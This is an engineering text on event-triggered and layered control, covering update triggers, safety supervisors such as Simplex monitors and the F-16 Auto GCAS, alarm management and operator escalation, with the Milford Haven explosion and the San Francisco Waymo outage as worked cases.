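Under a simpler rule, the controller updates when the drift reaches a fixed size d. Suppose x is at rest at zero, d is 0.1, and a constant disturbance of 0.5 begins. The controller updates after 0.20 time units, then after further gaps of 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.00. By then x is 0.5, an offset that any proportional controller would leave, and the command exactly cancels the disturbance. Since x now stays constant, the controller sends no more updates until the disturbance changes. If that happens once every 100 time units, the controller makes five updates in the time that a clock with period 1 would trigger 100.

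A self-triggered controller cannot skip as many updates in quiet periods. If the only information available is that the disturbance is never larger than 1, the schedule has to allow for x starting to move at that speed at any moment. At rest, the controller would therefore schedule an update every 0.1 time units, even if no disturbance ever came.

The fixed threshold loses some accuracy, because x may keep swinging within 0.1 of zero. It also gives very short gaps between updates when x is large. From x = 1,000, the first update comes after 0.0001 time units. Tabuada's rule can update too often close to the target, and the fixed threshold can do so far from it, so a common remedy is to wait until the drift exceeds both thresholds. In the example, with σ = 0.5, d = 0.1 and disturbances of at most 1, this combined rule leaves at least 0.077 time units between updates from any starting point.

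Event-triggered updating can reduce the number of updates needed even when the disturbance never stops. In *Comparison of periodic and event based sampling for first order stochastic systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) studied a randomly wandering variable x whose variance grows by 1 per time unit between updates. Each update instantly returns x to zero. If updates follow a clock with period h, the variance grows from 0 to h between them and averages h/2. If the controller instead updates when |x| reaches d, the average time between updates is d² and the average variance is d²/6. Setting d² = h gives both schemes the same average update rate, but the event-triggered variance is a third of the clocked variance. The clocked scheme does worse because it sometimes corrects x when it is already close to zero and at other times leaves it far away.

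The ratio rises to about 4.7 if the periodic controller holds its command constant between updates, as most real controllers do, while the event-triggered one still corrects x instantly. The ratio of 3 is fairer because it compares controllers that act in the same way.

Both figures assume that a sensor measures x continuously and that corrections take effect at once, but a slow planner needs time to calculate. If every correction is delayed by the average gap h, and the controller accounts for corrections that have not yet taken effect, both variances increase by h. They become 3h/2 and 7h/6, so the advantage shrinks from a factor of 3 to about 1.3. Triggering a planner by events therefore reduces random error much less when the planner's latency is as long as the time between its updates, though it still avoids unnecessary updates during quiet periods.

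### A trigger above a fast layer

The examples so far have only one layer. In a stack, the upper layer's command goes to a lower layer that takes time to follow it, and an engineer may want to ignore that delay when designing the trigger. Abdelrahim, Postoyan and Daafouz (2014), in *Event-triggered control of nonlinear singularly perturbed systems*, examine when this is safe. They assume that the lower layer is stable and fast, and base both the controller and the trigger on the reduced system, in which the lower layer settles instantly.

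The simple cascade from the earlier sections shows what goes wrong. Let x be a level's distance from its setpoint and z the scaled flow that changes it, with time in units of the outer loop's time constant. The upper layer now holds the flow setpoint at −x(t_k) between updates:

dx/dt = z

ε dz/dt = −x(t_k) − z

If the flow followed its setpoint at once, this would be the example above, and Tabuada's rule with σ = 0.5 would update every 1/3 of a time unit. But suppose the level is 0.01 below its setpoint and the flow is still 1. The flow cannot stop instantly, so the level passes its setpoint after about 0.01 time units. Until then, the leftover flow has the same effect as the constant disturbance, and infinitely many updates occur just before the crossing. Abdelrahim and colleagues conclude more generally that a rule can guarantee both stability and a minimum gap between updates for the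 slow model without guaranteeing a minimum gap for the full system.

Each update also disturbs the lower layer. Just before an update, the flow may be close to its setpoint. The update then moves the setpoint by the accumulated drift, which leaves the flow that much further away. A continuous controller avoids these jumps by moving the setpoint smoothly. How much of the jump remains at the next update depends on the separation between the layers. If updates are a third of a time unit apart and ε = 0.1, the flow covers 96% of the distance to its new setpoint before the next update. With ε = 0.5, it covers only 49%.

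Abdelrahim and colleagues allow for the jumps by following a composite Lyapunov function, V_x + √ε V_y, where V_x belongs to the slow part and V_y to the fast part. Outside a small region around the target, this function falls at a rate of at least μ/2 between updates. At an update it may rise by a factor of up to 1 + 2λε^(1/4), where λ depends on how strongly updates disturb the fast part. The fall outweighs the rise if the gap between updates is longer than

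(2/μ) ln(1 + 2λε^(1/4))

and their proof requires twice this length. A faster lower layer therefore permits more frequent updates, but because of the fourth root, making it 16 times faster only halves the bound on the relative rise.

They offer two ways to restore the minimum gap. One is a dead zone, the combined rule from the previous example, in which the controller ignores drift below a fixed size ρ. The state then converges to a small region around the target instead of the target itself. A smaller ρ shrinks the region but shortens the guaranteed gap, which also depends on how far from the target the system starts. The lower layer has to be fast enough for the chosen ρ and starting distance.

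The other is a fixed waiting time, T*. After each update the controller does nothing for that long, then applies the relative rule as usual. The state converges all the way to the target from any starting point, and the designer chooses the minimum gap between updates directly. This needs an extra assumption about how quickly the drift can grow, and T* has to stay below a limit that Abdelrahim and colleagues calculate from the system's constants. For the cascade, with V_x = x² and V_y the square of the flow's distance from its setpoint, the limit is exactly one time unit. If the outer loop's time constant is 15 seconds, as in the heated tank, the upper layer may wait up to 15 seconds between updates, provided the flow loop is fast enough.

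A long waiting time removes much of the benefit of using events. Postoyan and colleagues show that if T* is long compared with σ, the gaps between events are all close to T* and the scheme is nearly periodic. In the cascade with an ideal flow loop and σ = 0.5, any waiting time above a third of a time unit makes the scheme exactly periodic, because the drift always passes the threshold before the wait ends. According to Abdelrahim and colleagues, the waiting time gives a stronger guarantee about gaps than the dead zone, but the dead zone may need fewer messages on average. They cite simulations of an F-8 aircraft autopilot and recommend choosing between the two case by case.

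### How short the guaranteed gaps can be

The minimum time between events can be positive but too short to be useful. Chen and colleagues designed controllers and triggers from recorded data, without a model of the plant, and calculated this minimum gap for two simulated systems. One trigger sets its threshold in proportion to the state. The other sets its threshold from a list of functions that includes the state and nonlinear terms such as its sine. The second threshold is higher and gives longer gaps.

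| System and threshold | σ | Proven minimum gap | Shortest gap in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, state | 0.0402 | 0.0013 | 0.0030 |
| Polynomial system, list of functions | 0.0402 | 0.0022 | 0.0051 |
| Inverted pendulum, list of functions | 0.0045 | 0.000084 | 0.00017 |

For the pendulum with the state threshold, the proven minimum gap between updates is 0.000068. If the time unit is the second, as the model's value of 9.8 for gravity suggests, that is 68 microseconds, and a network designed for the worst case would have to carry nearly 15,000 updates a second. The balancing robot's tracking controller makes about one-eighteenth as many.

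These gaps are worst cases, and the average gap may be much longer. But the proven bounds are not especially conservative, since the shortest simulated gaps are only about twice as long. The gaps are short mainly because the stability condition requires a small σ. An engineer who needs a guaranteed message rate may do better sending messages at fixed intervals.

Some systems have no minimum gap between updates that holds for every state. In a linear system with finitely many state variables, a relative threshold guarantees such a gap because the state needs some minimum time to change by a given fraction of its size. The usual mathematical model of a vibrating beam has infinitely many modes, and there is no limit to how fast the higher ones vibrate. Some states therefore change by about as much as their own size in even the shortest interval.

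Baloul, Baudouin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* that this obstacle can be unavoidable. They construct a system that continuous feedback stabilises, but for which no rule for choosing update times, including a fixed clock, gives both bounded motion and a minimum gap that holds for every starting state, as long as the controller holds its command between updates. Their own trigger still avoids Zeno behaviour in such systems by adding to the threshold a positive term that can fade over time but never reaches zero, although it cannot guarantee how long the gaps will be.

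A uniform gap exists if only finitely many modes are unstable, as in many problems of heat flow and diffusion. The trigger can then depend only on the unstable modes, since the others decay on their own. Likewise, in a layered system, the trigger for the upper layer should respond to the slow variables that layer controls, not to every vibration below.

Wang and Fridman (2026), in *Constructive continuous and sampled-data control of nonstandard singularly perturbed parabolic systems*, combine event triggering with separate time scales for two coupled diffusion processes, one slow and one fast. Events trigger the sending of measurements, and the slow and fast measurements can be sent at different times. Commands update on a clock. Wang and Fridman's conditions exclude Zeno behaviour and give a specific upper limit for ε, whereas earlier results for such systems guaranteed stability only if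 ε was small enough.

### Checking the condition at regular intervals

Monitoring the triggering condition continuously needs dedicated analogue hardware. In *Periodic Event-Triggered Control Based on State Feedback*, Heemels, Donkers and Teel propose a compromise that suits ordinary digital controllers. The controller checks the condition at a fixed interval h and sends an update only if the condition holds. Updates are therefore always at least h apart, with or without disturbances.

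Their example is an unstable plant with two state variables, checked every 0.05 time units. With the relative rule, they prove stability for σ up to 0.2425. At this value and without disturbances, the shortest gap is three check intervals, or 0.15 time units. This agrees with an approximation by Postoyan and colleagues, in which the gap is σ times the size of the state divided by its speed under continuous control. For this plant the approximation gives gaps between 0.15 and 0.39, so the relative rule saves a fair number of messages even without disturbances.

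Heemels and colleagues also tested a rule that compares commands instead of states and sends an update only if the new command would differ enough from the old one. In a simulation with a disturbance and the threshold parameter σ set to 0.2, the gaps between updates ranged from 0.05 to 0.85. During the longest gap, the controller skipped 16 messages that it would have sent if it updated every 0.05. Larger values of σ save more messages but weaken the guarantee against disturbances, because the proven limit on how much the plant amplifies them grows with σ and becomes infinite as σ approaches 0.2532.

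Periodic checking detects events late. In the one-variable example with a fixed threshold of 0.1, suppose the controller updates at x = 0.9 and checks every h = 0.05 time units. The drift reaches the threshold after 0.11 time units, but the controller detects this only at 0.15, when the drift is 0.135. In general, the drift can exceed the threshold by up to h times the greatest speed of x. If the drift passes the threshold and returns between two checks, the controller misses the event.

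The stability proofs of Heemels and colleagues account for the checking times, so they hold even when an event is detected late. A hard limit such as a wall still needs its own margin because the system could cross it between checks, as in the maze, where the planner checked positions only at its own steps.

In a layered system, the fast controller can check whether the slow layer needs to update, because it already runs at a high rate and calculates the tracking error at every step. The balancing robot's controller could check 800 times a second whether the planner should run. If a person and the robot approach each other at 2.5 m/s, the distance between them changes by about 3 mm from one check to the next.

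The trigger also has to measure the right quantity. A robot can follow its plan perfectly while someone walks into its path, and a trigger based only on tracking error would not activate the planner. A second trigger would have to monitor the distance to obstacles. Even then, a lack of triggers could mean either that conditions are normal or that the sensor has failed. The designer can set a maximum interval after which the planner runs anyway. This reveals a dead sensor or a broken link, and it limits the age of the plan, as a fixed update rate would.

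## Supervisors that override or replace the fast controller

When an event trigger makes the slow layer send a better setpoint, the change doesn't help if the fast controller that must carry it out is faulty, or if the setpoint would arrive too late. Engineers therefore add supervisors that can take control of the actuator from the fast controller. Process plants use selectors and safety shutdown systems. Aircraft and robots more often use the Simplex design, in which a monitor replaces a complex controller with a simple, verified one.

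### Selectors

Suppose the heated tank's steam coil has a pressure limit. A pressure controller with this limit as its setpoint runs alongside the flow controller, and each outputs a valve opening. A selector sends the smaller output to the valve. The coil pressure is normally well below its limit, so the pressure controller outputs 100% and has no effect. If the flow controller outputs 80% and the pressure controller only 60%, the valve opens to 60%, and the water may stay below its setpoint until the pressure controller's output is no longer the smaller one.

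Skogestad gives rules for arranging selectors. A limit that a smaller input satisfies needs a minimum selector, as here, and a limit that a larger input satisfies needs a maximum selector. Suppose the coil also needs some minimum steam flow to keep water from collecting in it. The valve then needs two selectors in series:

u = min(u_pressure, max(u_flow, u_minimum))

The more important limit goes last, so the pressure limit takes precedence in any conflict. The valve's end stops act as a final pair of selectors that no controller can override.

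Engineers can also put the selector on the setpoint that an outer controller sends to an inner one. Skogestad considers this less general, because the outer controller must then be slow enough to keep its time scale separate from the inner loop's. With the selector at the valve, each controller can act at its own speed.

### Shutdown systems

A selector can't help if the steam valve sticks open. Hazardous plants therefore have a separate shutdown system with its own sensor, logic and valve. It closes a second steam valve and keeps it closed until an operator resets it, rather than trying to control the temperature. A spring usually closes this valve if the signal or the power fails, so most faults in the shutdown system also stop the process safely.

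If the valve sticks fully open, the tank's coil supplies about 94 kW and warms the water from 60 to 80 °C in about three minutes. The water reaches 85 °C nearly a minute later. Suppose 85 °C is the highest safe temperature and the shutdown system trips at 80 °C. If the system's thermometer lags by 10 seconds and the shutdown valve takes 5 seconds to close, the water warms only about 1.4 °C past 80 °C. A trip at 65 °C would leave more time but might stop production after an ordinary overshoot.

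### The Simplex design

A supervisor can make a tank safe by cutting off the steam, but an aircraft still has to be flown, so its supervisor needs another controller to hand over to. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes such an arrangement. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

A complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether a simple backup could still keep it safe. The complex controller may be a neural network, an elaborate optimiser or a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term run-time assurance for this and related designs. The safety proof covers the monitor and the backup but does not depend on how the complex controller behaves, so engineers can update that controller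 without repeating the proof.

The monitor needs a definition of the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. This set is smaller than the set of states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

For a simple system, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, with functions similar to the barrier functions of the two-layer robot controllers. For a more complex system, the monitor can check each command while the system runs. It predicts the state that the command would produce, then simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in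 a state where the system can safely remain, such as parked for a car, flying in circles for an aircraft or in a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

With the simulation, the backup doesn't have to be perfect. If it fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last path that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise as the path gets longer. A single simulated path also ignores uncertainty, so some monitors calculate all the states the system might reach. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) does this during operation.

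All these methods depend on a correct model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the dynamics enough to invalidate the original Simplex design. If a car's brakes lose half their force, its stopping distance doubles, and a monitor that still uses the old distance will act too late. Their version of Simplex adds a monitor for such uncertainty and a more robust backup.

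### How early the monitor must act

The backup needs time to take effect. In the worst case, the system becomes dangerous just after a check, so the delay T is the sum of the interval between checks, the time to decide and the time to switch. The faulty controller may keep making things worse throughout this delay, and the system must still be in the recoverable set when the delay ends.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v. The faulty controller can accelerate at up to a, and the backup brakes at b. To stop in time, the car needs a distance of at least

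d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from the speed the car has reached by then.

Let v be 20 m/s, a be 3 m/s² and b be 8 m/s². With no delay, the car needs 25 m to stop. In the table, the monitor takes 0.02 seconds to decide and the brakes take 0.15 seconds to respond. The last column gives the highest speed from which the car can stop if it detects the wall 40 m away.

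| Checks per second | Total delay | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Top speed with 40 m of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 s | 30.0 m | 23.4 m/s |
| 10 | 0.27 s | 32.6 m | 22.5 m/s |
| 2 | 0.67 s | 44.4 m | 18.7 m/s |

A slow monitor can keep the car safe only by making it drive more slowly. Raising the rate from 10 to 100 checks a second brings only a small gain, because the brakes then account for most of the delay.

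The same formula gives the longest acceptable interval between the monitor's checks. If the car must be able to drive at 20 m/s with 32 m of clear road, the total delay can be at most 0.25 seconds. Deciding and braking use 0.17 seconds of this, so the monitor must check at least every 0.08 seconds. A planner that updates twice a second may be adequate for choosing a route, but a monitor at that rate would be six times too slow. The monitor can run faster than the planner because it only has to evaluate one formula.

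A monitor that checks every command must run as often as the controller that sends them. The Simplex filter in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) checks each command by predicting the state one step ahead, and sends the backup controller's command instead if that state would be unsafe.

A monitor can run more slowly if the hazard it guards against develops slowly. The tank's shutdown system, for example, would be fast enough if it checked once a second. A stack may therefore need several monitors running at different rates. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with a monitor at each layer. The lowest protects the aircraft's stability, the next checks guidance commands, and the higher ones check waypoints and task allocation.

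### When switching makes a stable system unstable

Two controllers can each be stable and still drive a system away from its target if control keeps passing between them. Suppose both should bring two variables, x and y, to zero. Under controller A,

dx/dt = −0.25x + 2y

dy/dt = −0.5x − 0.25y

and under controller B,

dx/dt = −0.25x + 0.5y

dy/dt = −2x − 0.25y

Each controller alone makes the state spiral in to zero. The spiral is stretched along the x axis under A and along the y axis under B. If the state starts at x = 0, y = 1 under A, it reaches x = 1.35, y = 0 after 1.57 seconds, a quarter of a turn. If B then takes over, another quarter turn brings the state to x = 0, y = −1.82. Switching after every quarter turn increases the distance from zero by 35% each time, because each controller runs only during the part of its spiral that leads outwards.

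Lyapunov functions show how much time between switches is enough. The function V_A = x² + 4y² falls as e^(−λt) under A, with λ = 0.5 per second, and V_B = 4x² + y² falls at the same rate under B. At any point, one function is at most μ = 4 times the other. A switch can therefore multiply the relevant function by up to 4, and after N switches in a time t it is at most

μ^N e^(−λt)

times its starting value. If the switches are on average τ apart, N is about t/τ, and the bound shrinks to zero as long as

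τ > ln μ / λ

This is the average dwell-time condition, which here requires an average of ln 4/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds, between changes of controller. It resembles the minimum inter-event time of an event-triggered controller, but it constrains the average time between controller changes instead of the minimum time between updates.

The system can therefore remain stable despite occasional quick switches, but they may still make it unsafe. A switch that multiplies the function by 4 can double the bound on the distance from the target. Three such switches in quick succession could multiply that bound by eight, and the state may leave the recoverable set before the bound starts to shrink again.

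A monitor can't wait 2.8 seconds before an emergency takeover, so the wait has to come before control returns to the complex controller. Each takeover and return involves two switches, and the full cycle must last more than about 5.5 seconds on average. If a new takeover might immediately follow every return, the backup has to stay in control for that entire time.

The condition also assumes that both controllers bring the system to the same resting point. A driving controller and a backup that parks the car have different resting points, so engineers have to analyse repeated switching between them separately.

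### Handing control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between latched and unlatched monitors. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger condition ends. A latched monitor waits for a separate release condition, which may be a fixed time, a particular state or an operator's decision.

An unlatched monitor can chatter, or switch back and forth very quickly. Suppose the car's monitor assumes braking at 8 m/s², but the brakes deliver 9. At 20 m/s, braking then adds 2.5 m of spare stopping distance per second, while accelerating at 3 m/s² uses up 27.5 m per second. If the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, it allows acceleration for one interval, brakes for the next eleven, and repeats this about eight times a second. Such chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

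Hysteresis reduces chatter by using different thresholds for takeover and release. If the car must gain an extra metre of spare distance before the complex controller can take back control, each period of braking lasts about 0.44 seconds instead of 0.11. If it must gain 3 m, the car stops before the condition is met, which is probably the right outcome when there is a wall ahead. Hysteresis also creates a minimum dwell time, equal to the gap between the thresholds divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can recover. The gap must be larger than the sensor's noise, or noise alone could trigger switches.

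The actuator may also jump when control returns, because the two controllers want different things at that moment. Integrator windup makes the jump larger. Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by resetting the integral term. A proportional–integral controller's output is Ke + I, where e is the error, K the gain and I the integral term. If the actuator is at u when control returns, the controller sets

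I = u − Ke

so its first output is exactly u.

For example, suppose the tank has a single temperature controller with a gain of 4 kW per degree, and a limit controller has held the heat at 30 kW while the water cooled to 2 °C below its setpoint. The temperature controller's proportional term is then 8 kW, so when it takes over it sets its integral term to 22 kW, starts at 30 kW and increases the heat from there. Skogestad's anti-windup scheme does nearly the same thing continuously while a controller is overridden. An emergency takeover is different because the backup may have to move the actuator abruptly.

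### The F-16's automatic ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same design to a human pilot. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Its backup controller performs only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, and releases control once the aircraft is clear.

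The system must act late enough not to interfere with deliberate low flying. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used these times to set the nuisance criterion at 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less than 1.5 seconds left doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have reacted.

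That leaves little room for delay. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from his instructor had no effect. Auto GCAS took over around the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of that descent, the aircraft would fall about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

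Mark Skoog, who worked on the early tests, says in an account on the website of the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR that a pilot override of 0.3 seconds during a recovery caused the aircraft to lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore stopped pilots from overriding the system in roll and yaw. Pilots could still pull up harder or switch the recovery off with a paddle on the control stick.

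The requirements rank preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a sensor it needs has failed. One pilot in a study of the system said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Avoiding false recoveries therefore also helps prevent later crashes, because pilots are more likely to leave the system on.

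The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, as does the head of the company's Israeli business in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The manufacturer's count may be more recent.

These counts are good evidence that the takeovers work in service, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed and false recoveries. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will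 also start installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Small civilian aircraft need a different setting because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. After subtracting gravity, a 2 g pull-up has about a quarter of the upward acceleration of a 5 g one, so it needs about four times the height to recover from the same dive at the same speed. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) consider takeovers with 4 to 10 seconds left acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. Earlier takeovers could cause more nuisance, but their flight tests suggest that a choice of several escape paths can compensate for the gentler pull-up. The prototype caused few nuisance takeovers in 61 hours of flight, though the tests also found critical deficiencies in its software.

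LeClair and colleagues argue that a system that takes control of an aircraft to avoid a collision doesn't have to be perfect, but it must prevent more collisions than it causes. They treat a mistaken takeover as a more serious fault than a failed rescue, because it can endanger an aircraft that was flying safely.

### Monitors for learned controllers

Run-time assurance suits learned controllers because engineers can seldom prove how a large neural network will behave. During training, some developers also use a monitor, which they call a shield, so that the controller can learn by trial and error without damaging the machine.

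Hobbs and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how much this protection interferes with the main controller: how long the backup is in control, how much it changes the commands, how close to the limit it acts and how large a region it leaves to the main controller. The number of interventions alone can be misleading. Suppose a learned controller always drives at 20 m/s and starts braking safely 32 m from a wall. The monitor that makes 100 checks a second never intervenes, because it needs only 30 m. The monitor that makes 10 checks a second needs 32.6 m, so it brakes on every approach, although the controller drives the same way. A fair comparison therefore changes either the controller or the monitor and keeps the other the same.

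A smoother filter can change each command less. Like Rosolia and Ames's fast controller, it uses barrier functions to find the smallest safe correction, so it might ease off the accelerator where a Simplex monitor would brake fully, but it takes more computation. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies this approach to avoiding ground collisions. It also treats the F-16 system's do-no-harm rule as part of a complete design, so the recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or make it uncontrollable.

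Monitors can also supervise the slow layer. Most earlier work on autonomous driving checks for collisions or for leaving the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead checks whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to finish its mission, which means reaching its remaining checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. If the budget is battery charge, for example, a detour could be safe at every moment and still leave the car unable to reach a charger. The recoverable set is then the set of states from which the car can still reach one. Because the charge falls slowly, this monitor can run far less often than one that prevents collisions.

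## Escalation to human operators

A monitor can take over automatically only if engineers have foreseen the problem and built in a safe response. Other decisions go to a person, such as a plant operator, a remote assistant for a robotaxi fleet or the driver of a partly automated car. This person is the slowest layer in the control stack. People can handle situations that no designer planned for, but each can deal with only a few at a time.

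### What goes into an alarm

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. The threshold the designer chooses for an alarm determines how much time the operator has to respond.

Suppose the heated tank has an alarm at 65 °C, and its steam valve sticks fully open. The water passes 65 °C after about 40 seconds and reaches the shutdown system's trip point of 80 °C about 2.3 minutes later. The Safety Centre expects an operator to need ten minutes on average to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover, so the alarm comes too late to prevent a shutdown. If the valve instead sticks partly open and the coil supplies 58 kW, the water takes about 12 minutes to warm from 65 to 80 °C, and the operator has a fair chance of preventing the shutdown.

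A lower threshold would give more time, but ordinary overshoots would set off the alarm. Noise near the threshold can make an alarm chatter, as it can a safety monitor. Hysteresis is again the remedy, and NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) recommends applying it as a deadband. With a deadband of 1 °C, the tank's alarm would start at 65 °C but clear only at 64 °C.

Delays also reduce nuisance alarms. An on-delay of ten seconds filters out any shorter spike but leaves the operator ten seconds less to respond. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a while after the measurement returns to normal, which merges repeated alarms into one without delaying the first.

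Finally, each alarm needs a priority. The most common method, according to NIH, combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to prevent them. The Safety Centre recommends that about 80% of the alarms operators receive be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, the label doesn't help an operator decide what to do first.

### How many alarms a person can handle

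Three documents set the usual limits for process plants. They are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), from the International Society of Automation, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide known as EEMUA 191 from an association of industrial equipment users. The Safety Centre combines their limits for one operator's console as follows:

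| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

The Safety Centre compiled these figures in 2021, before the current editions of the IEC standard and EEMUA 191. ISA gives similar averages on its blog: fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, 12 is about the most that can be managed, and more than 30 is very likely too many. It adds that not everyone agrees, and that the numbers depend on the process and how complicated the responses are.

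The limits are based on the time an operator needs to respond to alarms. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering lists five steps in a response: detecting the alarm, investigating it, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking that it worked. An operator can do some of these steps for several alarms at once. According to the magazine, an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time if the alarms are simple, but not for many ten-minute periods in a row.

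An average can hide such bursts. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so a console that received all 144 in a quarter of an hour and none during the rest of the day would meet the target. Its operator would face nearly ten alarms a minute during the burst, probably in the only emergency of the day.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm and faced more than 12 times the rate that now counts as a flood.

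The alarms also did little to identify the fault. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the excess eventually overfilled part of the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticises the control panel's graphics for giving no overview of the process. Operators could view one part of the plant at a time, but no display compared what was entering with what was leaving. That comparison would have revealed the problem even though the valve's indicator was wrong.

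HSE also lists causes that a better alarm system would not have removed, including poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed. The staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A flood of alarms makes this mistake more likely, because operators tend to respond to each alarm with a local correction and have no time to consider whether to stop the whole process.

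One fault can cause hundreds of alarms because its effects spread to other equipment. Adding operators helps only a little, since each would see different symptoms. EEMUA 191 covers ways to reduce the number of alarms, such as grouping related ones and using logic to suppress those that follow from a known cause.

### When many vehicles need help at once

One fault in a plant can trigger many alarms for the same operator, and one outside event can make many machines in a fleet request help at the same time. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles that each send one request an hour, and each request takes an operator two minutes to answer. That is 2,000 minutes of work per hour, which keeps about 33 operators busy.

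A company with just 34 operators would leave its vehicles waiting, because requests don't arrive evenly. Under the standard queueing formula for random, independent requests, the average wait would be about two and a half minutes. With 40 operators, it would be under four seconds, so six extra people are enough to handle ordinary fluctuations.

Forty operators are far too few if all 1,000 vehicles send a request within five minutes. The requests again add up to 2,000 minutes of work, which takes 40 operators 50 minutes, so the last vehicle to send a request waits about 45 minutes. Keeping the longest wait to one minute would take more than 330 operators, ten times as many as an average hour requires.

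Even 50 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes that no vehicle needs help twice. If each vehicle resumes sending one request per hour once an operator has helped it, the queue takes about an hour and three-quarters to clear, because these new requests take up more of the operators' capacity of 1,200 requests per hour as more vehicles start moving again. If the event that caused the surge continues and each moving vehicle needs help more than 1.2 times per hour, the queue will not clear until the event ends.

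Planning based on averages fails here because it treats the requests as independent. If they were independent, about 83 would arrive in five minutes, give or take about nine, and 1,000 would be practically impossible. But requests can share a cause, such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

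Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), three days later. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also request confirmation before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some responses were so late that waiting cars added to the congestion.

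Waymo's account supports the queueing explanation, but readers can't check it in detail because Waymo does not give the number of requests, the number of staff answering them or the length of the delays. The total work may have been modest. If one in ten of the 7,000 crossings had led to a two-minute request, the requests would have taken staff about 23 hours. Three people could have handled them if they were spread evenly over eight hours, but it would have taken nearly 50 if they all arrived within half an hour.

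Unlike a waiting telephone call, a waiting car can also block the road. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the road might require moving particular cars first or several together, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Answering requests in the order they arrive may leave the most obstructive car until last.

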